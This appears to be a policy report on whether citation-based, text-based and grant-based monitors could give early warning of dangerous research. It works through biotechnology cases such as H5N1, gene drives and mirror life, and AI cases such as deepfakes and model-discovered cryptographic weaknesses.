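Their measure, the beauty coefficient *B*, compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual citations from the height of the line and divide by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. *B* is the sum of the results. Suppose a paper gets no citations until year 10 and then gets 20. The line rises by two a year, so *B* is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper that first got the same 20 citations in year 5 would score 40, and one whose citations grew steadily would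 score 0.

| Paper | Published | Awakened |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 |
| Turkevich and colleagues on making colloidal gold | 1951 | 1997 |
| Hummers and Offeman on preparing graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 |

The last of these papers began to be cited heavily three years after researchers found a practical way to make graphene, a closely related material. Its recipe had been in print for half a century, but now people had a use for it. A dangerous method could likewise become important if a new instrument or a finding elsewhere makes it practical.

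How common delayed recognition is depends on how long a delay has to be to count. Earlier work cited by Abramo and colleagues found that papers with few citations in their first three to five years very rarely became highly cited later. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, but a continuous range from slight delays to extreme ones. These findings are compatible, since extreme delays can be rare while milder ones are common. Treating every ignored paper as a possible threat would be impractical. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, notes that the chance of awakening falls steeply the longer a paper goes almost uncited.

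A paper without citations may be unimportant, or nobody may have found a use for it yet, and a monitor that waits for citations cannot distinguish the two cases. Someone who plans to misuse a paper can also read it without citing it, so the first misuse could come before the first surge in citations.

Awakenings often come from other disciplines. About 80% of the thousand most extreme cases received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field. A monitor that followed only virology journals could therefore miss engineers citing an old virology paper. Patents might give an earlier sign in some cases, and *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) examines whether inventors pick up such papers before other scientists do.

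A text monitor does not need to wait for a neglected paper to start attracting citations, but its assessment is based on what people understand on the day the paper is posted. To catch an old method that has become practical, someone would have to rerun the monitor on the archive whenever the relevant tools improve.

### Records that exist before the paper

To act before month 0, a monitor needs documents written before the paper, and grant records are the most promising. Research published in 2025 found that the topics a funder supports influence the topics of its sponsored papers about two years later. In the example, the funder decided 26 months before the preprint appeared, so an alert based on the award could come more than two years earlier than one based on the preprint's text. The funder could no longer refuse the grant by then, but the scientists could still change the experiment.

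A proposal provides an earlier record, but it contains intentions rather than results, and CSET found that researchers often cannot predict how a change will affect a pathogen. A two-year lag between topics is also a poor guide to when a particular project will produce a particular finding.

Access varies just as much as timing:

| Record | What it can reveal | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application | The plan, before anyone pays for it | The applicants, the funder and its reviewers |
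| Grant award | Usually a title and a short summary | Often the public |
| Study preregistration | The hypothesis and planned methods | The platform, and the public unless the authors delay release |
| Clinical trial registration | The treatment and the design of the trial | Usually the public |
| Conference abstract | Early results in a few hundred words | Those attending, and often the public later |
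| Preprint submission | The full paper, days before posting | The authors and the server's screeners |

Trial registrations are of limited use for early warning because they cover studies on people, not laboratory work such as modifying a virus. Conference abstracts can reveal results before the full paper, but they often lack the reference lists that citation methods need. In computer science, conferences give less advance notice because the conference paper is usually the main publication.

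Public grant data are also scattered. Javier and colleagues included grants in their scan of emerging topics, but users of ETO's map cannot do the same because ETO removed its funder information in December 2025. Outsiders rarely see rejected applications. Each funder can read the applications it receives, so it could screen them for misuse today without citation data. It would not see what the same laboratory had proposed to another funder, or what research a company planned to fund itself.

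## Would the method have given warning in biotechnology?

Whether a monitor can help depends on where and when a dangerous idea first appears in writing. Five cases from biotechnology differ widely in both: a mousepox virus that proved deadlier than its makers expected, a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals, gene drives, mirror life, and bacteria-infecting viruses with genomes designed by an AI model.

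The dates of the papers, warnings and policies are on record, but nobody ran a monitor on these cases at the time, so any account of what one would have shown is a reconstruction. This reconstruction assumes a citation monitor that sends an alert at a paper's fifth citation, a text monitor that scans each abstract on the day it appears, and a reviewer who reads the grant application. In the earlier worked timeline, the fifth citation came about 21 months after journal publication. Famous papers collect citations faster, so 21 months is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

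### Mousepox: a surprise from one experiment

In 2000, as Petro recounts, an Australian experiment accidentally made mousepox more virulent. The researchers were working on pest control, and mousepox does not infect people. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. Critics attacked its publication at once, and again in 2002, when the anthrax letters and the synthesis of poliovirus had made open publication in biology a political issue. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended reviewing such "experiments of concern" in advance. The first federal policy on dual-use research of concern followed in 2012, eleven years after the paper.

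A citation monitor would have had nothing to detect before February 2001, and its alert could have come as late as November 2002, after the second round of criticism. A text monitor could have flagged the abstract on the day of publication, but human readers noticed the paper just as quickly. A grant reviewer might have missed the danger, because the proposal would have been about controlling mice.

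Later in 2001 two virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the same journal that scientists could have predicted the result from papers already in print. If they were right, a specialist who read the proposal with misuse in mind might have objected in time. That specialist would have needed to know what the older papers implied, which can't be learned from a count of their citations.

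### H5N1: a programme its funder knew about

The H5N1 experiments grew out of a large, open literature. More people caught the virus from birds in the early 2000s, and the Congressional Research Service gives an estimated fatality rate of about 60%. The virus did not spread easily between people, and whether it could gain that ability was an obvious question for the field. NIH funded two studies that addressed it.

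The controversy began before the two papers were published. According to Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, it began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a virus that could pass between mammals. The papers came out in May and June 2012, after the researchers had voluntarily stopped work. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) describes this pause as a 60-day moratorium, but Yandell says it lasted until January 2013.

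Official action came in stages over about six years. The 2012 policy applied to federal funders. In February 2013 the US health department began a pre-funding review of proposals likely to produce H5N1 viruses that could spread between mammals through the air. A draft policy for research institutions came out the same month, and The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reports that it became final in September 2014. A month later the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research. In December 2017 the health department replaced its H5N1 review with one covering any enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service notes that no other agency introduced such a review under that year's White House guidance.

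A citation monitor might not have sent its alert until early 2014, a year after the researchers had resumed work. It could have shown much earlier that research on bird flu was growing, but that growth had an innocent explanation, since the virus was killing people. A text monitor that scanned published abstracts would have been months behind the news.

The grant reviewers were in a far better position to give warning. Their files are not public, so this too is inference, but an application to study how H5N1 might spread between mammals could hardly have hidden its purpose. NIH funded the work because it expected the results to help the world prepare for a pandemic. If that was a mistake, it was a mistake of judgement, and a better detector would not have prevented it, though a rule requiring a second opinion before the award might have.

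### Gene drives: an old idea and a new tool

A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a whole wild population. Researchers hope to use one against malaria by altering the mosquitoes that carry it. The British geneticist Austin Burt described a version of the idea in 2003, but it was hard to carry out until the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical about a decade later.

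Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at MIT, worked out the CRISPR version of a gene drive in 2013. In July 2014 Esvelt and colleagues published the idea along with a call for regulation, before anyone had reported building such a drive. A working version in fruit flies appeared in early 2015. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, writes that Esvelt argued almost immediately against using gene drives for profit until safeguards were in place and their use against malaria was established. In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that gene drives were not ready for release into the wild.

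Biotechnology was the most favourable of the five cases for a citation monitor. Counting from July 2014, the alert would have come by April 2016, two months before the National Academies reported and before anyone had released a gene drive. Gene drive research was also growing quickly by then. But the alert would have pointed to a paper in which the inventors described the danger, so a reader of that paper would have had the same warning up to 21 months sooner.

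A text monitor instructed to look beyond pathogens and toxins could have flagged the 2014 paper at once. Most of the official lists name pathogens and toxins, so they don't cover mosquitoes. A grant reviewer would probably have seen few warning signs before 2014, because the new idea was an insight about an existing tool. After that, every proposal to build a gene drive gave a funder a chance to set conditions.

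### Mirror life: thirty years of published warnings

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators rely largely on molecules that fit together by shape, so they might fail to recognise or stop a mirror bacterium. No such organism exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a RAND paper (Glickstein, 2026), suggests that scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years.

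The idea of a mirror organism has long been in print. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, traces it to Louis Pasteur in 1860. In 1992 chemists reported the first mirror protein, and others warned that year in *Science* that a mirror organism "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Ireland (2026) notes in *Danger in the mirror* that they also urged anyone hoping to create life to think this through first.

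No single paper since then counts as the enabling one. Dozens of groups, some in drug companies, have made steadily larger mirror molecules, with notable papers in 2016, 2021 and 2022. Their usual aim is medicine, since mirror drugs last longer in the body. A separate community was trying to build ordinary living cells from scratch. Some of its members recall in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began work on a mirror cell around 2018.

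In February 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) brought together about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists to suggest bold projects. Ornes reports that mirror bacteria were a favourite. NSF then made two awards worth nearly $4 million. The Congressional Research Service quotes their stated aim as "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

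### How the 2024 warning came about

The warning began with people who were deliberately looking for dangers. Around 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, started compiling research on catastrophic biological risks. According to Ornes, someone on its biosecurity team suggested mirror life, and in 2019 the organisation began funding Esvelt to study biosecurity, including the risk from mirror life. Zimmer (2024) reports in the *New York Times* that Esvelt took the concern to Open Philanthropy. The two accounts may describe different moments.

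In February 2022 Esvelt explained the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping he would find a flaw in the argument. Relman could not find one, and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. Each found something in it that was new to them, and none could dismiss it.

By late 2023 the conversations had become an organised effort in which the group asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. One participant was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared in the 2019 NSF funding. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who first heard of the idea in 2024, was not worried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. Hand changed position after considering that immune cells must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies, and that their sensors may not fit a mirror cell.

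The group spent the second half of 2024 writing up its case and briefing governments and funders in private. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, describes an embargoed call that autumn in which John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, told a security committee what was coming. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They called for a halt to any effort to create mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues gave up their own work on them.

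Publication came 34 months after that dinner. An alert could not have saved all of that time, because the experts had to learn enough of one another's fields to judge the argument.

### What followed, and who thinks a ban premature

Public reaction was muted, but institutions responded. By April 2025, 96 experts had endorsed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no one still pursuing mirror life. Several American funders, including the Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on misuse.

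The strongest step came on 28 July 2026, the date that NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives for the U.S. Government policy on high-risk life sciences research. A footnote in the policy prohibits federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms", which rules out federal funding for the stated goal of the two awards that NSF had made seven years earlier. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation of a news story from *Science*, notes that no government has yet outlawed the research and that some scientists consider a ban premature.

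They raise two kinds of objection, the first of which concerns the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete and survive poorly. Others point out that certain sugars on the surface of cells already occur in both forms and that immune systems recognise both. Researchers could test part of this without making any organism, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed low-risk experiments for this.

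The other objection is that restrictions would come too early. Zhu argues that a mirror organism is far beyond present science, noting that the Westlake University group needed nearly four years to make one large piece of mirror protein. If distant possibilities justified moratoria on basic research, Zhu writes, biology, chemistry, physics and computer science would all need precautionary rules. Zhu has a stake in the matter, but also first-hand knowledge of the difficulty. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist and company founder quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, also warns against restricting research too early.

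The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Zhu accepts a prohibition on creating dangerous organisms of either handedness, and the scientists behind the warning want research on mirror drugs to continue. They disagree about the steps between mirror drugs and mirror organisms, above all about building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would stop before building one, because the remaining steps to a mirror organism would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants mirror ribosomes because they could speed up drug discovery. The American footnote does not resolve this disagreement.

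Zhu proposes a checkpoint instead of an early ban. Governments would wait until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and would then restrict mirror organisms, which would still be much harder to make. Whether this is safe depends on how long a mirror cell would take to follow an ordinary one. The American funding ban came 19 months after the public warning and 53 months after Esvelt and Relman first discussed the danger. Governments that moved at that pace might be too late if the gap were under two years, but could safely wait if it were a decade. Nobody knows how long it would be, and either way someone would need to watch the literature for the milestone.

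### What a monitor could have shown about mirror life

The most likely route to a mirror bacterium combines research on mirror molecules with research on synthetic cells, according to slides presented at the National Academies. Glass told Ornes that the chemists did not know how far the cell builders had got, and that the cell builders did not know how large the chemists' molecules had become. Their ignorance of each other's progress is the best argument for a monitor. A program like Salatino's Augur, which looks for established topics that researchers are starting to combine, might have shown the two fields converging by 2019, three years before Esvelt spoke to Relman.

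A monitor that tracked growth would probably have missed mirror biology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the field as a tiny fraction of synthetic biology, and the field's papers accumulated over three decades without a sudden rise. A text monitor could have found the milestone papers, but most of them were drug research, and their abstracts would have read that way.

Even a perfect map of the two fields would have left out immunology, which was the decisive one. The danger became clear when chemists and cell builders talked to people who understood immunity, but no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. From an alert, the 30 attendees would have learned that two exciting lines of research were coming together, which was already their reason for wanting to fund the work.

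A grant reviewer could have raised the question in 2019 without a monitor, by comparing the awards with the 1992 letter. The awards stated the goal openly five years before the warning, and the letter was in one of the world's best-known journals. A language model instructed to search for published objections to each proposal could also have raised the question that year.

### Viruses of bacteria, designed with AI

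In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted a preprint on bioRxiv reporting that an AI model had designed working virus genomes. The viruses infect only bacteria, and doctors may one day use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections. The worry is that a similar model could design viruses that infect people.

The main enabling work was public by February 2024, when a team from the same institutions posted a preprint about an earlier version of the model. The developers were also the first to act on the danger. They excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data and disclosed that they had done so.

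A citation monitor could well have picked up the 2024 preprint before September 2025, because AI applied to biology was a busy area and the model attracted attention. This is the only one of the five cases in which citations to an enabling paper might have produced an alert before the result that caused concern. But the alert would have been about a general tool with many uses, not the particular use that led to that result.

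In both years, a text monitor could have flagged the work on the day it was posted. But a program like the one Sharma and colleagues ran on bioRxiv starts by filtering papers against lists of dangerous agents. Those lists don't include a harmless virus that infects bacteria, so the first filter would probably have discarded the paper. A federal grant reviewer may have had no proposal to read, because the Arc Institute funds its own scientists.

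Oversight barely covers this kind of work. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. It does apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent from such a design. The White House science office is also to convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

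### Which kinds of danger suit citation methods?

Citation methods cannot warn of a surprise like the mousepox result, because the danger was not in the literature until the paper appeared, and that one paper was enough to create it. Only a text monitor or an alert editor could respond in time to affect even the follow-up work.

Citation-based warnings add little for a programme like the H5N1 studies. The funder knows the plan years before the first citation, so it is more useful to decide who reviews the application and what they may refuse.

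Citation-based methods are better suited to long-discussed possibilities, because there is a body of work to map and usually more than one step left to take. Even for these, people named the danger before a citation monitor could have found it, in 1992 for mirror life and in 2014 for gene drives. A monitor could still help by measuring how close the possibility has come. Someone first has to decide which milestones matter, and RAND has begun to do this for mirror life. A program could then watch for papers that cite the relevant work and report when a milestone is near. The 2025 virus genomes also partly fit this pattern, since a general tool appeared 19 months before its application.

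### The trouble with remembered cases

The five cases are a poor sample for testing a warning system because they were all listed after somebody raised an alarm that people remember. The list omits topics that grew quickly and harmed nobody, as well as any dangerous papers that nobody noticed. Like the list of famous biotechnologies used to test DELPHI, it can be used to measure recall but not false alarms.

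In *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, Batalis used ETO's Map of Science to examine 15 fast-growing clusters of research that combine AI with biology. About a third of their papers, 9,109, had funding information, so the clusters held roughly 27,000 papers in all. They include work on detecting crop diseases, which helps farmers and has so far proved harmless. They also include work on designing medicines, which is mostly beneficial but harder to declare completely safe, because a tool that designs helpful molecules might also design harmful ones.

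Batalis was studying scientific competition and did not rate the clusters for risk. A monitor based on growth would have flagged all 15 with equal confidence, including both crop diseases and the model behind the virus genomes. Someone who looked back only at the virus genomes would conclude that growth had been a good signal of risk.

Another weakness of the five remembered cases is that none has led to a known attack or outbreak. A monitor that flagged all five would have matched the judgment of the people who were worried, but this would not prove them right. If Ellington is correct about mirror bacteria, the most thoroughly argued of the five warnings was a false alarm.

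### The five cases compared

The first three columns after the case names are matters of record. The last three are reconstruction.

| Case | Enabling papers | First alarm | Oversight | Citation monitor | Text monitor | Grant reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | 2001 | Critics, on publication in 2001 | Advice in 2004; US policy in 2012 | Nothing beforehand; alert by late 2002 | The result, on publication | A pest-control project |
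| H5N1 | 2012 | Announcement of the results, 2011 | Voluntary pause and US policy in 2012; review before funding from 2013, broadened in 2017; funding pause in 2014 | A growing field; alert on the papers by early 2014 | The abstracts, months after the news | The aim, before the work began |
| Gene drives | 2003 for the idea; 2014 for the CRISPR version | The inventors, 2014 | Advice in 2016 | Alert by April 2016, before any release | The proposal and its risks in 2014, if not limited to pathogens | Little before 2014; later projects |
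| Mirror life | Many steps from 1992 | Chemists, 1992; 38 scientists, 2024 | US funding ban in July 2026 | Perhaps two fields converging; no sudden growth | Milestones that resembled drug research | The explicit goal, 2019 |
| AI-designed viruses of bacteria | 2024 for the model; 2025 for the genomes | The developers, 2024 | US monitoring group announced in 2026; computer design still permitted | Perhaps the model, before the genomes | Both preprints, if not limited to listed agents | Possibly no federal application |

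## Would it have given warning in artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence looks like a better subject for a citation monitor than biotechnology. AI researchers post preprints early, others often cite them before formal publication, and computing was among the fields where Klavans and colleagues forecast growth best. This helps with dangers that researchers discussed openly for years, but not with capabilities that come from scaling up a known method or from an unreleased model.

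### Two dangers that grew in public

In 2014 researchers in Montreal introduced a way to train two neural networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. The early images were small and blurry. By June 2016 another group could use an actor's expressions to control a different person's face in an ordinary online video. The danger became widely known in December 2017, when journalists reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos.

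Under the same assumptions as in the biotechnology cases, a citation monitor would have sent an alert about the 2014 paper by September 2016, about 15 months before those reports. A text monitor could have flagged the 2016 paper 18 months before the reports. Either alert would have left time for a website to write rules or a legislature to start work on a law.

But the citation alert would have pointed to the wrong technique, because the first deepfake software used autoencoders, an older kind of network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The text alert would have described the new ability correctly, but its reader would still have had to guess who would use it and against whom.

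The idea that computers could find software flaws by themselves was public for about as long. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems found and repaired flaws without human help. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers had tried. Language models now find so many flaws that people struggle to check and fix them all.

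A decade's notice is of limited use, because defenders needed to know when these systems would become good enough to overwhelm them. Paper counts do not measure how good a system is, so an alert in 2017 might have looked much like one in 2024.

The Map of Science does not single out this danger either. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* describes a search that found 84 clusters relevant to both subjects. Eight of them had at least 1,000 new articles in five years and a growth rating of 90 or more. The fastest-growing, on the security and safety of language models, was rated 99.97, and one on AI-generated text was rated 99.77. The article also names two clusters on federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the data, and one on synthetic data. None of these five is about using AI to find software flaws. Research on that may be in a cluster too small for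 the filter, or in an older one on software testing.

The two fastest-growing clusters, on securing language models and detecting their output, also grew in response to a capability that already existed. Researchers rushed into this work because the models had spread.

The categories that analysts use can lag too. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, presented two methods for picking out papers on cybersecurity, language model development and chips. CSET already had categories for AI, robotics and several other fields, but it added the one for language model development two years after the release of ChatGPT. Before that, a user could have found such papers under natural language processing, a much broader field.

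### More computing power, no new topic

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI is less varied than it looks because most of its methods harness the results of one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, a company can make its models much more capable by repeating the process with more data and more chips. A paper on the new model would cite much the same work as the last one and use similar words, so an algorithm would put both in the same cluster.

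OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020. It had essentially the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but more than a hundred times as many weights, and it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Both models used the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and tested mainly on translation. A citation monitor would have flagged the transformer paper by late 2019, but a reviewer would have read about an improvement in translation, not the abilities that GPT-3 later showed.

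*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance in somewhere between 2 and 22 months, which is faster than hardware improved. Increased computing power still contributed more to the overall gains than algorithms did, including the transformer.

Large gains in efficiency may not create a new topic either. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a leading Chinese developer, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. That run cost about $0.5 million. A stronger model cost about $4 million, and Magic estimates that matching it with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million. Such savings could let many more groups train a capable model, but a map of science would show only more work on language model training.

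The argument works less well for 2023 to 2025. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models clearly improved in that time, so nearly all the progress must have come from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason.

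### Training models to reason

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of progress sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup in Epoch's own capabilities index to about April 2024.

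Reasoning models had a distinct training method that a monitor could have found. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without fully explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published a method and a comparable model in January 2025. A text monitor could have flagged DeepSeek's paper immediately, but by then the public had been using a reasoning model for four months.

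Some of the ingredients were public earlier. In 2022 Google researchers showed that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. A program that looks for topics researchers are starting to combine might then have searched for links between language models and reinforcement learning. But those links already existed, because developers were using reinforcement learning to make chatbots follow instructions. The new use would have strengthened an existing link, and that is much harder to notice than the appearance of a new one.

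Once the method was known, further gains may have needed no new idea. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Others attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with the companies' own research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of training a year after OpenAI. Neither cause would have created a new topic in the literature.

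The transformer and reasoning by reinforcement learning both mattered a great deal, so the argument about computing power is too strong if it means that new methods never matter. Both were described in papers, so a monitor could flag each once, but it would then have little to report during the years when companies scaled them up.

### The cryptography results of 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to check that a message comes from its stated sender. An international team including Léo Ducas designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate in a US government competition for new standards and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

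On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything yet.

The second announcement was more serious but gave much less detail. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly, but they named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but both plan to move their own systems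 to newer encryption standards by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had planned.

| Possible source of warning | Before the HAWK announcement | Before the December statement |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the affected cryptography | A public design, expert reviews and an open question | Unknown, because the companies named no algorithm |
| Public results from AI models | Solutions to open problems in mathematics | The HAWK result |
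| Private notice | HAWK's designers, in June | The US government, on an undisclosed date |
| Official public notice | – | 2 December |

Earlier cryptography papers had left open a question on which an attack on HAWK depended, and the model settled it after an extensive review of the literature. A program that collects unanswered questions might have listed this one among thousands of others. But experts had been studying HAWK for years, and nothing in their papers could have shown that someone was about to succeed.

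The better clues came from AI. In the preceding months, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had solved open problems in mathematics, on which cryptography depends. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. An attentive reader of these announcements might have expected progress in cryptography, but not which scheme would be affected or in which month. Outside cryptographers had little chance to test for such progress themselves because the model was still unreleased, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) noted the next day.

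Checking the results also took time. In the same project, the model took about a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. HAWK's designers knew of the problem with HAWK at least four weeks before the public did.

In its July post, Anthropic gave a kind of warning about December by asking how researchers should react if a model found weaknesses that attackers could exploit immediately. A text monitor that covered company websites could have flagged the post four months before the joint statement. A citation monitor at its usual pace might not have sent an alert about the HAWK paper until April 2028.

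Even a good reader could have looked in the wrong place, because Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, the branch that includes HAWK. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses are unrelated to those papers. The first official public sign came on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies announced that day that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

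A citation monitor still has nothing to count, because there is no paper. Publishing one could help attackers, so the secrecy is easy to defend, but it also prevents outsiders from working out how much time passed between the discoveries and the announcement. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third group could too, and a group that wanted to exploit them would have good reason to stay silent.

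### What companies keep private, and what some publish

AI companies were publishing less about their best models well before these results. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the changes as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

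One DeepMind researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not "imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that other companies also withhold work they might once have shared.

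A six-month embargo delays a text monitor and a citation monitor equally. The review may do more damage, because it reportedly made work that could expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products harder to publish. Such papers are among those a monitor for dangerous capabilities would most need.

Methods can still move between companies when researchers change jobs. Nolan reports that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people through public information. It also found that DeepMind was losing expertise in language models and gaining it in robotics. A monitor could use such data to see how a company's research focus is changing, perhaps before any paper appears, but not what its researchers have found.

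DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia are much more open. They release the weights of their base models, often with a paper on how they trained them. Magic could therefore test those models on its own data, but not the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT. The papers may also reveal roughly what the more secretive companies are doing, as DeepSeek's account of reasoning did.

This makes the literature more useful than you would expect from the secrecy alone. But it gives little early warning about the open models themselves, because the paper and the weights tend to appear at about the same time, so an alert about the paper comes too late to affect the release.

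### Signals inside the companies

A company can measure a model long before it publishes anything about it. One of the simplest measures is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text during the first and most general stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Testers give the model part of a text and record the probability it assigned to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power.

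Better models have lower loss and perplexity. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its loss is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 ≈ 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, as if there had been four equally likely words each time.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, using its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. OpenAI could see each model's score as soon as it had run the test, but it did not publish the scores until nine months after the change.

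Raschka describes recent work on pretraining as boring, with gains from decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. Research like that is unlikely to form a fast-growing cluster, so the literature might not have shown the jump sooner. But the forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains it. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled with pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Interviews may have been a better source than papers for following OpenAI's progress.

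Loss has serious limits as a warning. It leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much it misses in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as in the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The pattern may differ at the leading companies. Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because it depends on the test data and on how each model divides text into pieces.

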